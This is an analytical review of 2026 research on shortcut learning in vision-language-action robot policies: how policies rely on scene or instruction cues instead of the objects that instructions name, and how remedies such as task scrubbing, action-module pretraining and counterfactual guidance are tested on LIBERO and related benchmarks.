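
In most VLAs, a newly added action module turns the vision-language model's output into movements. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this module learns the shortcut because it starts from random values and its training images vary far more than its instructions. Early in training, the module improves fastest by matching scenes to movements, and the resulting updates can also damage the vision-language model's ability to process language.

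As a remedy, Xu and colleagues train the module in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict movements from images, with the instructions hidden and the vision-language model frozen. This stage is meant to teach the module the range of movements that make sense in a scene before it has to choose among them, though it may look like deliberate training in the scene shortcut. In the second stage, they insert new layers between the existing ones, provide the instructions, and train the whole module on movements that match them. Learned weights control how strongly the vision-language model's features affect each layer, which helps preserve what the module learned about movement.

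The clearest evidence comes from a simulated pick-and-place test that randomises the layout, camera angle and instruction. Each scene contains four objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose the right one about a quarter of the time. The table gives success rates in percent for four versions of Xu and colleagues' policy. In two of them, training the action module could not alter the vision-language model.

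| Action module pretrained? | Vision-language model also trained? | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| no | no | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| yes | no | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| yes | yes | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Pretraining the module helped in every column. When the vision-language model was also trained, pretraining raised success by 10 points on familiar objects and by 28 on new ones. The larger gain on new objects suggests better use of their names, but new objects also have unfamiliar shapes, which a module with better motor skills would grasp more reliably. Counting how often the arm chose the right object, separately from how often it succeeded, would distinguish these explanations.

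Protecting the vision-language model without pretraining the action module helped little and made performance worse with new containers. This is evidence against the view that damage to the language model is the main cause of the problem. On a real arm, Xu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects and pi-0.5 succeeded in 36, but the two policies differ in much more than this remedy.

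### Scrubbing the task out of the picture

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tried to make the visual cue itself harder to use. They first created a shortcut deliberately so that they knew exactly what it was. In their main experiment, a policy learned two LIBERO tasks that involve bowls in different places. During training, the camera always filmed each task from its own angle, so the angle identified the task as reliably as the instruction did.

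The test then runs crossed trials, which pair the first task's instruction with the second task's camera angle and the reverse. In these trials, a policy that follows the instruction goes to a different bowl from one that follows the angle. Gerigk and colleagues report success on crossed trials and a shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl's location. They also report ordinary success, with instruction and angle paired as in training.

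Pi-0 followed the camera angle in 99% of crossed trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one used in pi-0 made it highly prone to the shortcut. Being larger or more capable in general did not protect a model from the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues traced the difference by blocking the action module's access to one kind of input at a time. In the early layers, the picture pushed the module's internal state towards the task that matched the camera angle. The instruction corrected this in SmolVLA's later layers, but in the shortcut-prone models the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

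Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training. It averages the visual features of all the camera images and tries to tell from them which task the robot is doing. The overall objective is

*loss = action loss + w × task loss*

where the task loss measures the classifier's error and *w* sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error in the normal way. Between it and the visual features sits a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the correction on the way back. The layers that produce the features therefore change in this direction:

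*update to visual layers = −(gradient of action loss) + w × (gradient of task loss)*

The minus sign makes the features more useful for choosing movements, and the plus sign makes them less useful for predicting the task. As the classifier learns a new way to recognise the camera angle, the visual layers change to make that harder. The instruction stays the same, so it becomes the easier guide to the task. SmolVLA's visual layers are normally frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable adapter that the reversed correction could update.

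Gerigk and colleagues repeated the experiment in RoboTwin, another simulator, where the robot puts a cube on a blue mat to the left or a red mat to the right, and the background colour indicates the task. They left out MiniVLA because it could barely do the task. The table shows averages over three training runs, in percent, without and then with scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model, and SmolVLA-VLM starts with an untrained action module.

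| Policy | LIBERO: crossed success | LIBERO: shortcut rate | LIBERO: ordinary success | RoboTwin: crossed success | RoboTwin: shortcut rate | RoboTwin: ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 | 0 → 83 | 100 → 0 | 90 → 89 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |
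| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 | – | – | – |
| pi-0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| pi-0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

For pi-0 on LIBERO, scrubbing removed the shortcut and raised crossed success from 0% to 48%, while ordinary success hardly changed. In the other 52% of crossed trials, the arm failed without going for the wrong bowl. SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove, yet its crossed success rose from 10% to 73%, so scrubbing must also have helped it handle an unfamiliar combination of task and view.

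Pi-0.5 is the main exception. On LIBERO, two of its three training runs lost the shortcut, while the third still followed the camera angle in more than 80% of crossed trials. Average success on ordinary trials fell from 66% to 45%. On RoboTwin, Pi-0.5 completed the instructed task in 39% of crossed trials and attempted the one matching the background in another 39%, which is close to what choosing between them at random would produce. Random choice would also lower success on ordinary trials, which fell from 97% to 57%. Scrubbing seems to have broken the link to the background here without making the policy reliably follow the instruction.

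Gerigk and colleagues used a physical two-armed robot and paired each side with a cup colour. A harder version also put a blue towel in the background for one of the tasks. In that version, SmolVLA's crossed success rose from 47.5% to 92.5% and SmolVLA-V1's from 0% to 100%. These figures come from one training run per condition.

The method has two limitations. The weight *w* ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and task, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it by looking at crossed trials from a single training run. A developer who doesn't know which cue the policy is using can't build those trials, and nobody yet has a reliable way to set the weight from ordinary data. The classifier also can't distinguish a misleading cue from a useful one. The two tasks in these experiments shared nearly everything but the cue, but in a typical dataset corn may appear only in scenes where the task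 is to pick it up. Scrubbing could then make the corn harder for the policy to detect. This risk is an inference from the loss, since all the experiments used just two tasks.

### Why attention to words is not control by words

Scrubbing doesn't remove the task from the picture. While training was under way, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but simple classifiers trained afterwards could still read the task from the visual features. To find out what had changed, Gerigk and colleagues compared how far the action module's internal state moved when they swapped the instruction and when they swapped the camera angle:

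*language share = effect of swapping the instruction / (effect of swapping the instruction + effect of swapping the view)*

They measured both effects along the line between the module's states for the two training tasks. Scrubbing sharply raised the language share. That suggested a more direct remedy, penalising the action module for attending to the image. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much one part of the network reads from another. The penalty raised the language share above 90% in every model tested.

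This remedy worked for SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, though not quite as well as scrubbing. But pi-0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of crossed trials and succeeded in 3%, and pi-0.5 followed it in 79% and never succeeded. By Gerigk and colleagues' measure, language dominated the internal state of both models, but the camera angle usually determined where the arm went.

Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows. One likely reason is that information from the words and the image mixes early. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in pi-0.5, the parts of the network that represent the words and the image can exchange information before the action module reads from either. A module that reads mostly from the words can therefore still pick up the camera angle from them. Timing may also matter,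 because the language share is measured on the first frame of a trial, and the image could become the main influence while the arm is moving.

Finding the requested object in a policy's internal representations doesn't show that the policy follows the instruction either. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from a policy's internal representation of the instruction. The classifiers were almost always right, even though the arm almost always went to the old object. Their accuracy is unsurprising, because the instruction contains the object's name. To show that the words control the arm, an experiment has to change only the words and find that the arm's behavior changes.

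### Does the named object ever move?

Even that isn't enough to show grounding. In Gerigk and colleagues' RoboTwin test, the blue mat is always on the left and the red one on the right. A policy that had learned to move left for one sentence and right for the other would pass every crossed trial without looking for a mat, and its language share would rise as well. When the named target stays where it was in training, greater use of language may be only a memorised response to a phrase. This is an inference from the tests' design, and Gerigk and colleagues claim only that their policies follow the instruction over the cue.

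The same problem affects remedies that add new requests to old scenes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) add 59 new tasks to existing LIBERO layouts and argue that identical layouts force a policy to understand language. The policy does have to tell the sentences apart, but it could treat each one as a label, as in LIBERO's goal suite. Training pi-0.5 on demonstrations of a single new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones only from 0% to 28%. After training on 16 of the new tasks and LIBERO's 40 original ones, pi-0.5's success rate across all 59 new tasks was 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before. A policy that had learned to connect the words to the objects should have improved on the other new tasks too, although the limited fine-tuning may also have held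 it back.

LIBERO-CF also keeps its layouts, but its tasks with unfamiliar objects partly guard against learned positions, since fine-tuning can't have taught the policy where those objects belong. In these tasks, guidance raised the rate at which pi-0.5 touched the named object from 20.7% to 36.4%, which is better evidence of grounding than a gain on familiar objects.

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of change on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO. One version swaps the objects' positions but keeps the request, and the other keeps the scene but requests a different object. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. Lian and colleagues trained the LangForce policy to choose movements from which the instruction can be inferred, so that it couldn't succeed by ignoring the words.

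| Policy | Objects moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 27 | 28 |

LangForce responded to new requests far more often than pi-0.5 but coped with moved objects only a third as often. Xu and colleagues suspect that tying movements tightly to the instruction made the policy neglect visual input. That would be close to shortcut substitution, because the policy would be responding to the phrase instead of the scene. However, Lian and colleagues didn't build LangForce from pi-0.5, so the comparison doesn't show what their remedy changed.

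APT did best with both moved objects and new requests, which is hard to achieve by memorising scenes or phrases. Most of its advantage came from the spatial suite, where it reached 62% on each version. On the other three suites it averaged about 15% with moved objects and 16% with new requests. A policy can also respond to a new request without locating the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved the object named in the instruction, pi-0.5 usually sent the arm to where that object had been in training.

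## Can a policy obey the words and still ignore the object they name?

A robot policy can learn a movement for each word and perform it without checking where the named object is. To expose such a policy, a tester has to arrange the scene so that the learned movement leads to the wrong object.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test, a simulated coffee-making task with a red and a blue object, one at the top and one at the bottom. Some instructions named a position and others a colour. The researchers fine-tuned three VLAs on certain pairings of instruction and layout, then tested them on new combinations of the same instructions and layouts. For example, when the training instruction said "red", the red object was at the bottom, but in the test it was at the top. All the objects and places had appeared in training, so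 unfamiliar movements can't explain the errors. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object, in percent.

| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| pi-0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 was right every time when the instruction named a position, but wrong in 95% of trials when it named a colour. A policy that guessed, or that ignored the colour word and always took the same object, would be right half the time on average. GR00T-N1.6 must therefore be using the word. The researchers call this a lexical-kinematic shortcut, in which "red" triggered the downward movement that had gone with it in training.

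The perfect score on positions may come from the same shortcut. "Top" calls for the same movement in both layouts, so a policy that has memorised a movement for each word gets those trials right even if it ignores both objects. The researchers kept GR00T-N1.6's vision encoder and language model fixed during fine-tuning and trained only the parts that connect them to movement. Fine-tuning therefore didn't change how the language model processes the word "red", and the policy must have learned the shortcut in the parts that were trained.

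The other two policies failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to take the top object whatever the instruction said, which explains its 95% on "red". Pi-0.5 often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the learned downward movement and the sight of the red object above cancelled each other out. They give no trial counts, but every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per instruction. At that number, GR00T-N1.6's scores are distinguishable from guessing, but pi-0.5's are hard to tell apart from it.

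### Telling the two shortcuts apart

GR00T-N1.6's error is an example of the instruction shortcut, in which a policy responds to an instruction by repeating a movement or going to a place it learned in training, regardless of where the named object is now. Moving the object is not enough to distinguish this from the scene shortcut, in which the policy does the task it associates with the scene. Suppose the butter was always on the left in training, and a tester swaps it with the milk and asks for the butter. A policy using either shortcut would go left.

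The tester can tell the two shortcuts apart by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object, such as the soup. The scene shortcut still sends the arm to the butter. The instruction shortcut sends it to wherever the soup stood in training, even if something else is there now.

| What guides the arm | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's old place | The scene's original target |
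| The instruction | The object's old place | The newly named object's training place |
| The named object | The object itself | The object itself |

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on six VLAs, using five scenes from LIBERO's object suite where the three predicted places differ. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded, so a clumsy grasp of the right object still counts as the right choice. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at each place. Each policy had 100 or 200 trials per test.

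| Policy | Moved object: went to it | Moved object: went to its old place | New request: went to the scene's target | New request: went to the named object's training place | New request: went to the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| pi-0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| pi-0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
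| pi-0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

New requests clearly divided the policies. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA followed the scene, while the three pi policies followed the instruction to a remembered place. Moving objects alone would have shown no difference among the first five policies. None of the pi policies reached the newly named object in more than 1% of trials, so a tester who only checked whether a new request changed the arm's movement would have wrongly concluded that they understood it.

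The choice of scenes matters because LIBERO's object suite puts the requested object in one of only two places. If the newly named object and the scene's original target were in the same place when requested during training, both shortcuts lead to the original target. Jiang and colleagues found that policies in this suite nearly always went for the original target, and the instruction shortcut may explain some of those trials.

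A model doesn't always show the same shortcut. In Gerigk and colleagues' crossed trials, pi-0 followed the scene and SmolVLA didn't, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Gerigk and colleagues had built a visual cue into their training data, so the data probably matter as much as the model.

### Familiar movements, adjusted by sight

The point where the gripper closes shows little about the rest of the movement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials of pi-0.5 on all four LIBERO suites. A person watched each trial and compared the robot's behaviour with the original task, the changed task and the other training tasks.

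In 69% of the trials, the robot did something familiar. It did the original task in 52%, another training task in 15%, and a mixture of familiar pieces in about 1%. It did the changed task, at least roughly, in 27%, and moved without any recognisable plan in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and agreed on 91% of them about whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T-N1.7, a model with a different design, did something familiar in 73% of the same tests.

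The overall figure depends on the mix of tests, because the familiar behaviour could still be correct in some of them. Excluding those tests, the figure was 87%. The table gives trial counts for some of the changes separately. Its last three columns do not cover every trial.

| Suite and change | Trials | Did the original task | Did another training task | Did the changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
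| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Object: target shifted by 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Object: swapped and shifted | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The switches to another training task are the clearest sign of the instruction shortcut. Because the goal suite's tasks share one scene, the scene can't explain the new behaviour. Only the words had changed, and the robot responded with a task it knew instead of the one they described. Trials in which the robot kept to the original task are harder to interpret, because it may have followed the scene or treated the new sentence as close enough to the old one. The 69% therefore combines both shortcuts.

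The last three rows show how the robot used its cameras. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm usually went to the old place and picked up whatever was there. When they did both, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials. So the policy moved the arm to a memorized area and then used vision to grasp whatever object was there, rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

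Moving an object a short distance is a weak test of grounding. Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the goal suite to new spots and left their old places empty. Pi-0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. Pi-0 reached 42.5% of the nearest group and none of the others. Pi-0's link between name and object must be weak if it works only within 20 cm of the object's usual place.

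Chen and colleagues also found an error in the public evaluation code for LIBERO-PRO, which gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task. When given the correct instruction, pi-0.5 succeeded on 11% to 53% of new requests, depending on the suite. This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' comparison, in which pi-0.5 succeeded on 1% and APT on 28%. When Zhang and colleagues tested both policies on three of the suites, pi-0.5 succeeded on 29.6% of new requests and APT on 30.9%. With moved objects, pi-0.5's success rate was 31.7% and APT's was 18.8%.

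### Has the policy lost track of the object?

A policy that goes to the wrong place may be unable to match the name to the object in its camera image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* supports this explanation and attributes the problem to the compromises that make robot control fast. The researchers tested whether a vision-language model could point to places described in words on still images. Reducing the model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered its score from 27.5 to 6.0. Training on spatial and robot data raised the score to 29.5, but restricting the model to a single low-resolution image lowered it to 7.5. The researchers measured these large losses in a model answering questions, not in the policies that failed the coffee test.

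Zhang and colleagues measured the policies' attention from the words of an object's name to the part of the image that showed the object, and compared it with the average over the image. In pi-0.5, attention to the object after it had moved was 6.4 times the average. Attention to the same spot was only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named a different object, so the attention depended on the name. In the four other policies measured, attention to the object stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

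Pi-0 and pi-0.5 start from the same vision-language model, whose attention follows moved objects. Pi-0 had already lost this pattern during its general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. The explanation that the policy has lost the object is therefore plausible for pi-0, but it doesn't fit pi-0.5. In the scenes with a new request, the name's attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the average, but the arm reached that object in only 2 of 200 trials.

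Pi-0.5 might locate the object and never pass the result on to the arm, or pass it on and have something stronger override it.

### Blocking one route at a time

To decide between these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of pi-0.5 while it worked. The model represents the images, the instruction and the planned movement as units called tokens, which exchange information through attention. Information from the instruction can reach the movement tokens directly or through the image tokens. The route through the image tokens could mark the soup in the picture and guide the arm to it.

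Blocking a route means giving its connections zero weight in every layer and at every step. The picture, the instruction and the other route stay the same. The researchers ran 200 trials with moved objects under each condition. They credited no reaches in two of the five tasks, because the moved object in those tasks stood where the policy had learned to reach for other things. Under this rule, the unblocked policy was credited with 29 reaches.

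| Condition | Reached the moved object (of 200) | Went to the object's old place (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the route through the image eliminated pi-0.5's 29 reaches for the object, so that route was guiding the arm to the object's location. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and cut trips to the object's old place by about half. The same instruction was therefore pulling the arm towards the object through the image and towards its old place through the direct route.

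Blocking a route could also lower the number of reaches just by damaging the policy, so the researchers also tested the blocked policy in the original scenes. With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials, so that route was almost unnecessary in familiar scenes. In a larger repeat, with the route through the image blocked, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its training place, because both lead to the same spot. This is also why ordinary LIBERO scores don't measure the conflict.

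Because words and image mix early in pi-0.5, the direct route may also carry information from the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the movement tokens a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. In the soup task, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 trials when the movement tokens read the soup instruction, and in 9 when they read an instruction for another object or no instruction. In the orange juice task, an instruction for another object sent the arm to that object's training place in 16 of 50 trials, whereas the juice instruction never sent it there. An instruction that the movement tokens read directly can therefore send the arm to the place learned for its object. But only one of the two instructions in each task had this effect, so the effect varies from object to object.

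It doesn't depend on the object's name alone, either. Hiding only the name from the movement tokens left the number of reaches at 30. The tokens for the other words already carry information from the name, and the movement tokens can presumably still get it from them.

Even with the direct route blocked and reaches counted in all five tasks, pi-0.5 missed the moved object in 96 of 200 trials. Part of the reason is that it doesn't locate every object well. The words "barbecue sauce" drew less attention to the bottle than another object's name did. Removing a shortcut can't help when the model doesn't link a name to its object. With the direct route blocked, pi-0 still moved the arm to the old place in 198 of 200 trials, which fits its weak attention to moved objects.

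### Replacing the policy's internal state

Chen and colleagues intervened on the whole internal state instead of a route. Pi-0.5's vision-language part turns the picture and instruction into stored values, which its action module uses to plan movements. The researchers first took 45 trials from the goal suite in which the robot had switched to another training task. For each trial, they computed the stored values for the changed instruction and for all ten training instructions, using the same picture. In 34 of the 45 trials, the training instruction whose values were closest to those for the changed instruction was the one for the task the robot had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified the right task in 22 trials.

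A match like this doesn't show that the values cause the robot's choice, so in the next experiment the researchers replaced those values. The robot worked in one task's scene with that task's instruction, but at every decision the researchers substituted values computed from another task's opening image and instruction. They did this for 50 pairs of tasks, with four trials each.

The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of the 200 altered trials and in none of the 200 control trials, which kept the original values. The policy completed the original task in every control trial but in none of the altered ones. GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly, with 121 of 200 trials redirected. So this state controls where the arm goes. No robot completed the substituted task, which is unsurprising because the stored picture never changed as the arm moved.

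Since the substitute contained another task's picture as well as its words, either could have caused the redirection. In a narrower test on the 45 goal trials, Chen and colleagues kept the picture and replaced only the instruction. They measured how closely the resulting change in the planned movement matched human demonstrations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The change scored 0.44 against demonstrations of the substituted task and 0.18 against those of the others. The words do steer the movement, though the test covered only a single decision.

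A policy can change its movements in response to an instruction without connecting the words to the objects it sees. On recordings from a real robot arm, changing only the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, and changing only the picture did so in about one fifth. The proportions were similar for a policy that almost never reached objects in new places and for retrained policies that usually did. A measure of how strongly words control the arm would have given them all similar scores.

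### Following one policy through a remedy

These experiments show that a policy can rely on either shortcut, and that pi-0.5 relies on both to some degree. They don't show that a remedy for one causes the other. OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene and pi-0 follows the instruction, but they differ in architecture and training, and neither was produced by applying a remedy to the other.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing one policy with and without a remedy. They applied counterfactual action guidance, Fang and colleagues' method for amplifying an instruction's effect, to pi-0.5 and moved the objects. Without guidance, the arm reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials. With guidance, it did so in only 5, and in most trials it went to the butter, which stood where the soup had been. Guidance had the opposite effect for orange juice, increasing reaches from 14 to 47 of 50. The average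 over three suites changed little, from 62.6% to 61.1%.

This comparison isolates the remedy well because guidance changes none of the policy's weights and both versions started from the same positions. Zhang and colleagues use the two routes to explain the soup result. In their account, guidance amplifies everything the instruction contributes, including the pull towards a remembered place. That pull was stronger than the pull towards the object for the soup, but not for the juice.

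The soup result shows that a remedy for the scene shortcut can strengthen the instruction shortcut for a particular object, but it isn't a full case of shortcut substitution. The arm found the soup itself much less often, whereas in substitution, grounding stays about the same. Zhang and colleagues also moved the object, so both shortcuts led to the same place and their trials can't show whether reliance on the scene fell. Fang and colleagues had found that guidance made pi-0.5 touch the scene's original target less often, but they used other scenes and a version of the method with a second policy. Giving the guided policy new requests in unchanged scenes and recording which of the three places the arm went to would show whether one shortcut had replaced the other.

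Chen and colleagues repeated their 381 tests on a version of pi-0.5 retrained with counterfactual examples, and familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. But they had also changed which parts of the model were trained, so the examples may not account for the whole drop. The 47% also combines the original task with other training tasks, so a larger fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

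## Why would reliance move to another cheap cue?

Suppose a robot faces a table with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right. In training, background A always comes with the instruction "red" and a reach to the left, and background B with "blue" and a reach to the right. At least three rules reproduce every demonstration. Under the background rule, the robot reaches left in front of A and right in front of B. Under the word rule, it reaches left for "red" and right for "blue". Under the grounded rule, it finds the cup of the named colour and reaches for it.

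A developer now adds demonstrations of both instructions in both backgrounds. The background rule gives the wrong movement half the time, so a policy that follows it has a high training loss. The word rule still fits every demonstration, because the red cup is always in the same place. To rule out the word rule, the developer has to swap the cups' positions in some demonstrations.

Even then, a policy may not have to look for the named cup. Two instructions and two layouts make four combinations, and it can memorise a direction for each one. It needs only a sign of which layout it faces, such as a dark patch on one side of the image. The table shows the percentage of demonstrations each rule gets right if all combinations in a training set are equally common.

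| Training set | Background rule | Word rule | Memorised combinations | Grounded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both instructions in both backgrounds | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with the cups exchanged in half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns differ only when the cups stand somewhere new. Two cups can be arranged in six places in 30 ways, so with two instructions a policy would have 60 combinations to memorise, while the grounded rule stays the same for all of them. The layouts also have to vary independently of everything else. If the developer filmed every exchanged layout in front of a third background, a policy could follow the word rule in front of A and B and reverse it in front of the third.

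A remedy excludes the rules that its data or loss contradicts, and the agent then learns one of the remaining rules. Shortcut substitution occurs when that rule is another shortcut. A rule may also be only partly excluded. If the new pairings of instruction and background make up only 10% of the demonstrations, the background rule is still right 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found something like the memorised combinations on LIBERO's object suite. They retrained pi-0.5 after adding mirrored copies of the demonstrations, so that the same instruction went with two layouts and two movements. With copies mirrored left to right, the policy succeeded in 93% of trials in the original layout but in only 1% after the target and another object swapped places, compared with none without the copies. Two versions that mirrored and then shifted the scene reached 1.6% and 7.6% after the swap. A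 policy that had learned to look for the named object should have done far better. Memorisation is only the most likely explanation, though, because they don't report success in the mirrored layouts. Later runs that combined these copies and trained on all four suites did much better.

### What the demonstrations leave undecided

Xu and colleagues put a limit on how much a policy can gain from its instruction. Write *a* for the movement, *ℓ* for the instruction and *v* for the picture. *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits, and *I* is the information the instruction adds about the movement once the policy has seen the picture:

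*I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε*

The instruction can add no more information about the movement than the picture leaves uncertain about the instruction. If the picture nearly always reveals the instruction, that uncertainty is at most a small number ε, and a policy that never reads instructions can get within ε of the lowest possible loss. Glossop and colleagues' lower bound concerns the same quantity.

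In the cup example, the original demonstrations leave no uncertainty because the background identifies the instruction. Adding both instructions in both backgrounds raises the uncertainty to one bit, all of which the instruction resolves. But the word rule uses that bit as fully as the grounded rule does. The bound therefore explains why a policy can ignore its instruction, but it doesn't separate these two ways of using one.

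The assumption behind the bound holds better for some datasets than for others. Ten LIBERO goal tasks share one scene, so the opening picture leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction. But once the arm is moving towards the bowl, the picture reveals much of the task, and most training pictures come from the middle of a movement.

Xu and colleagues also argue that gradient descent favours the policy that ignores instructions because it is simpler, but their bound doesn't prove this. They further argue that after a first stage of training without instructions, the remaining loss will push the policy to use the words. But by their own bound, the words can lower that loss by at most ε, so the incentive is no larger than before. Their pretraining may still help for another reason, such as letting the action module learn the movements and the meaning of the words separately.

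Exchanging the roles of picture and instruction gives the matching limit for the word rule:

*I(a; v | ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ)*

If "red" always means a reach to the left, the word alone determines the movement, and the picture adds no information. In real demonstrations the cup's exact position varies, so the picture is useful, but only for small corrections.

Chen and colleagues apply this argument to how pi-0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 learn. They contrast a grounded policy with a lookup, which finds the most similar training instruction and performs the movement paired with it. Both pi-0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 learn by flow matching, in which the network receives a demonstrated movement mixed with random noise and predicts the difference between the two. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average difference over all demonstrations that fit the input. If the instruction nearly determines the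 movement, that average hardly changes when the network replaces the full input with the matched training instruction. The lookup's loss is therefore almost as low as the grounded policy's.

This shows that a lookup can fit the demonstrations, but not that training finds one. It does predict that more demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help. Chen and colleagues tested pi-0.5 after training it on 25%, 50% and 100% of LIBERO's original demonstrations for the same number of steps. In every suite and with every amount of data, success with exchanged objects or new requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below ordinary success. In the object suite, success with exchanged objects fell from 39.6% to 23.8% with more demonstrations. On a real arm, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 1 of 50 trials with objects in new places, and a policy trained on 400 succeeded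 in 3.

Changing the objective without changing the scenes didn't help either. Chen and colleagues trained the policy further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the original tasks in the original scenes. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its success with exchanged objects and new requests changed by no more than 4 percentage points in any suite. Although the robot could try new movements, it could still earn the reward by repeating remembered ones.

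### Why the simpler rule tends to win

When a shortcut and the grounded rule both fit, which one a network uses depends on how it learns. The most relevant proof, for a small network, comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026). In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, they study a task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs match, while a third input agrees with the right answer in most examples. The grounded rule has this form once the cups trade places, because the word and the layout determine the direction only together. The background would correspond to the third input.

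The network has one hidden layer and also receives many irrelevant inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that its response to the third input grows exponentially early in training. Soon the network gives the correct answer with high confidence wherever that input agrees with the answer. Those examples then add little to the loss, and learning of the matching rule remains suppressed. By the time a similar network without the third input would have learned the rule, this one is right on nearly all the examples where the third input agrees with the answer and wrong on nearly all the others.

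The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share, the network eventually also learns the matching rule but keeps the shortcut. A few counterfactual demonstrations in a large dataset could therefore leave a policy with the shortcut but not the matching rule, and a larger share could leave it with both.

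*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Early in training, the shortcut grows faster than the relevant feature if

*strength of the shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of the relevant feature*

where α is how often the shortcut agrees with the answer. A shortcut twice as strong as the relevant feature meets this condition if it is right 95% of the time, since 2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but not if it is right 70% of the time. The theorem covers only the start of training.

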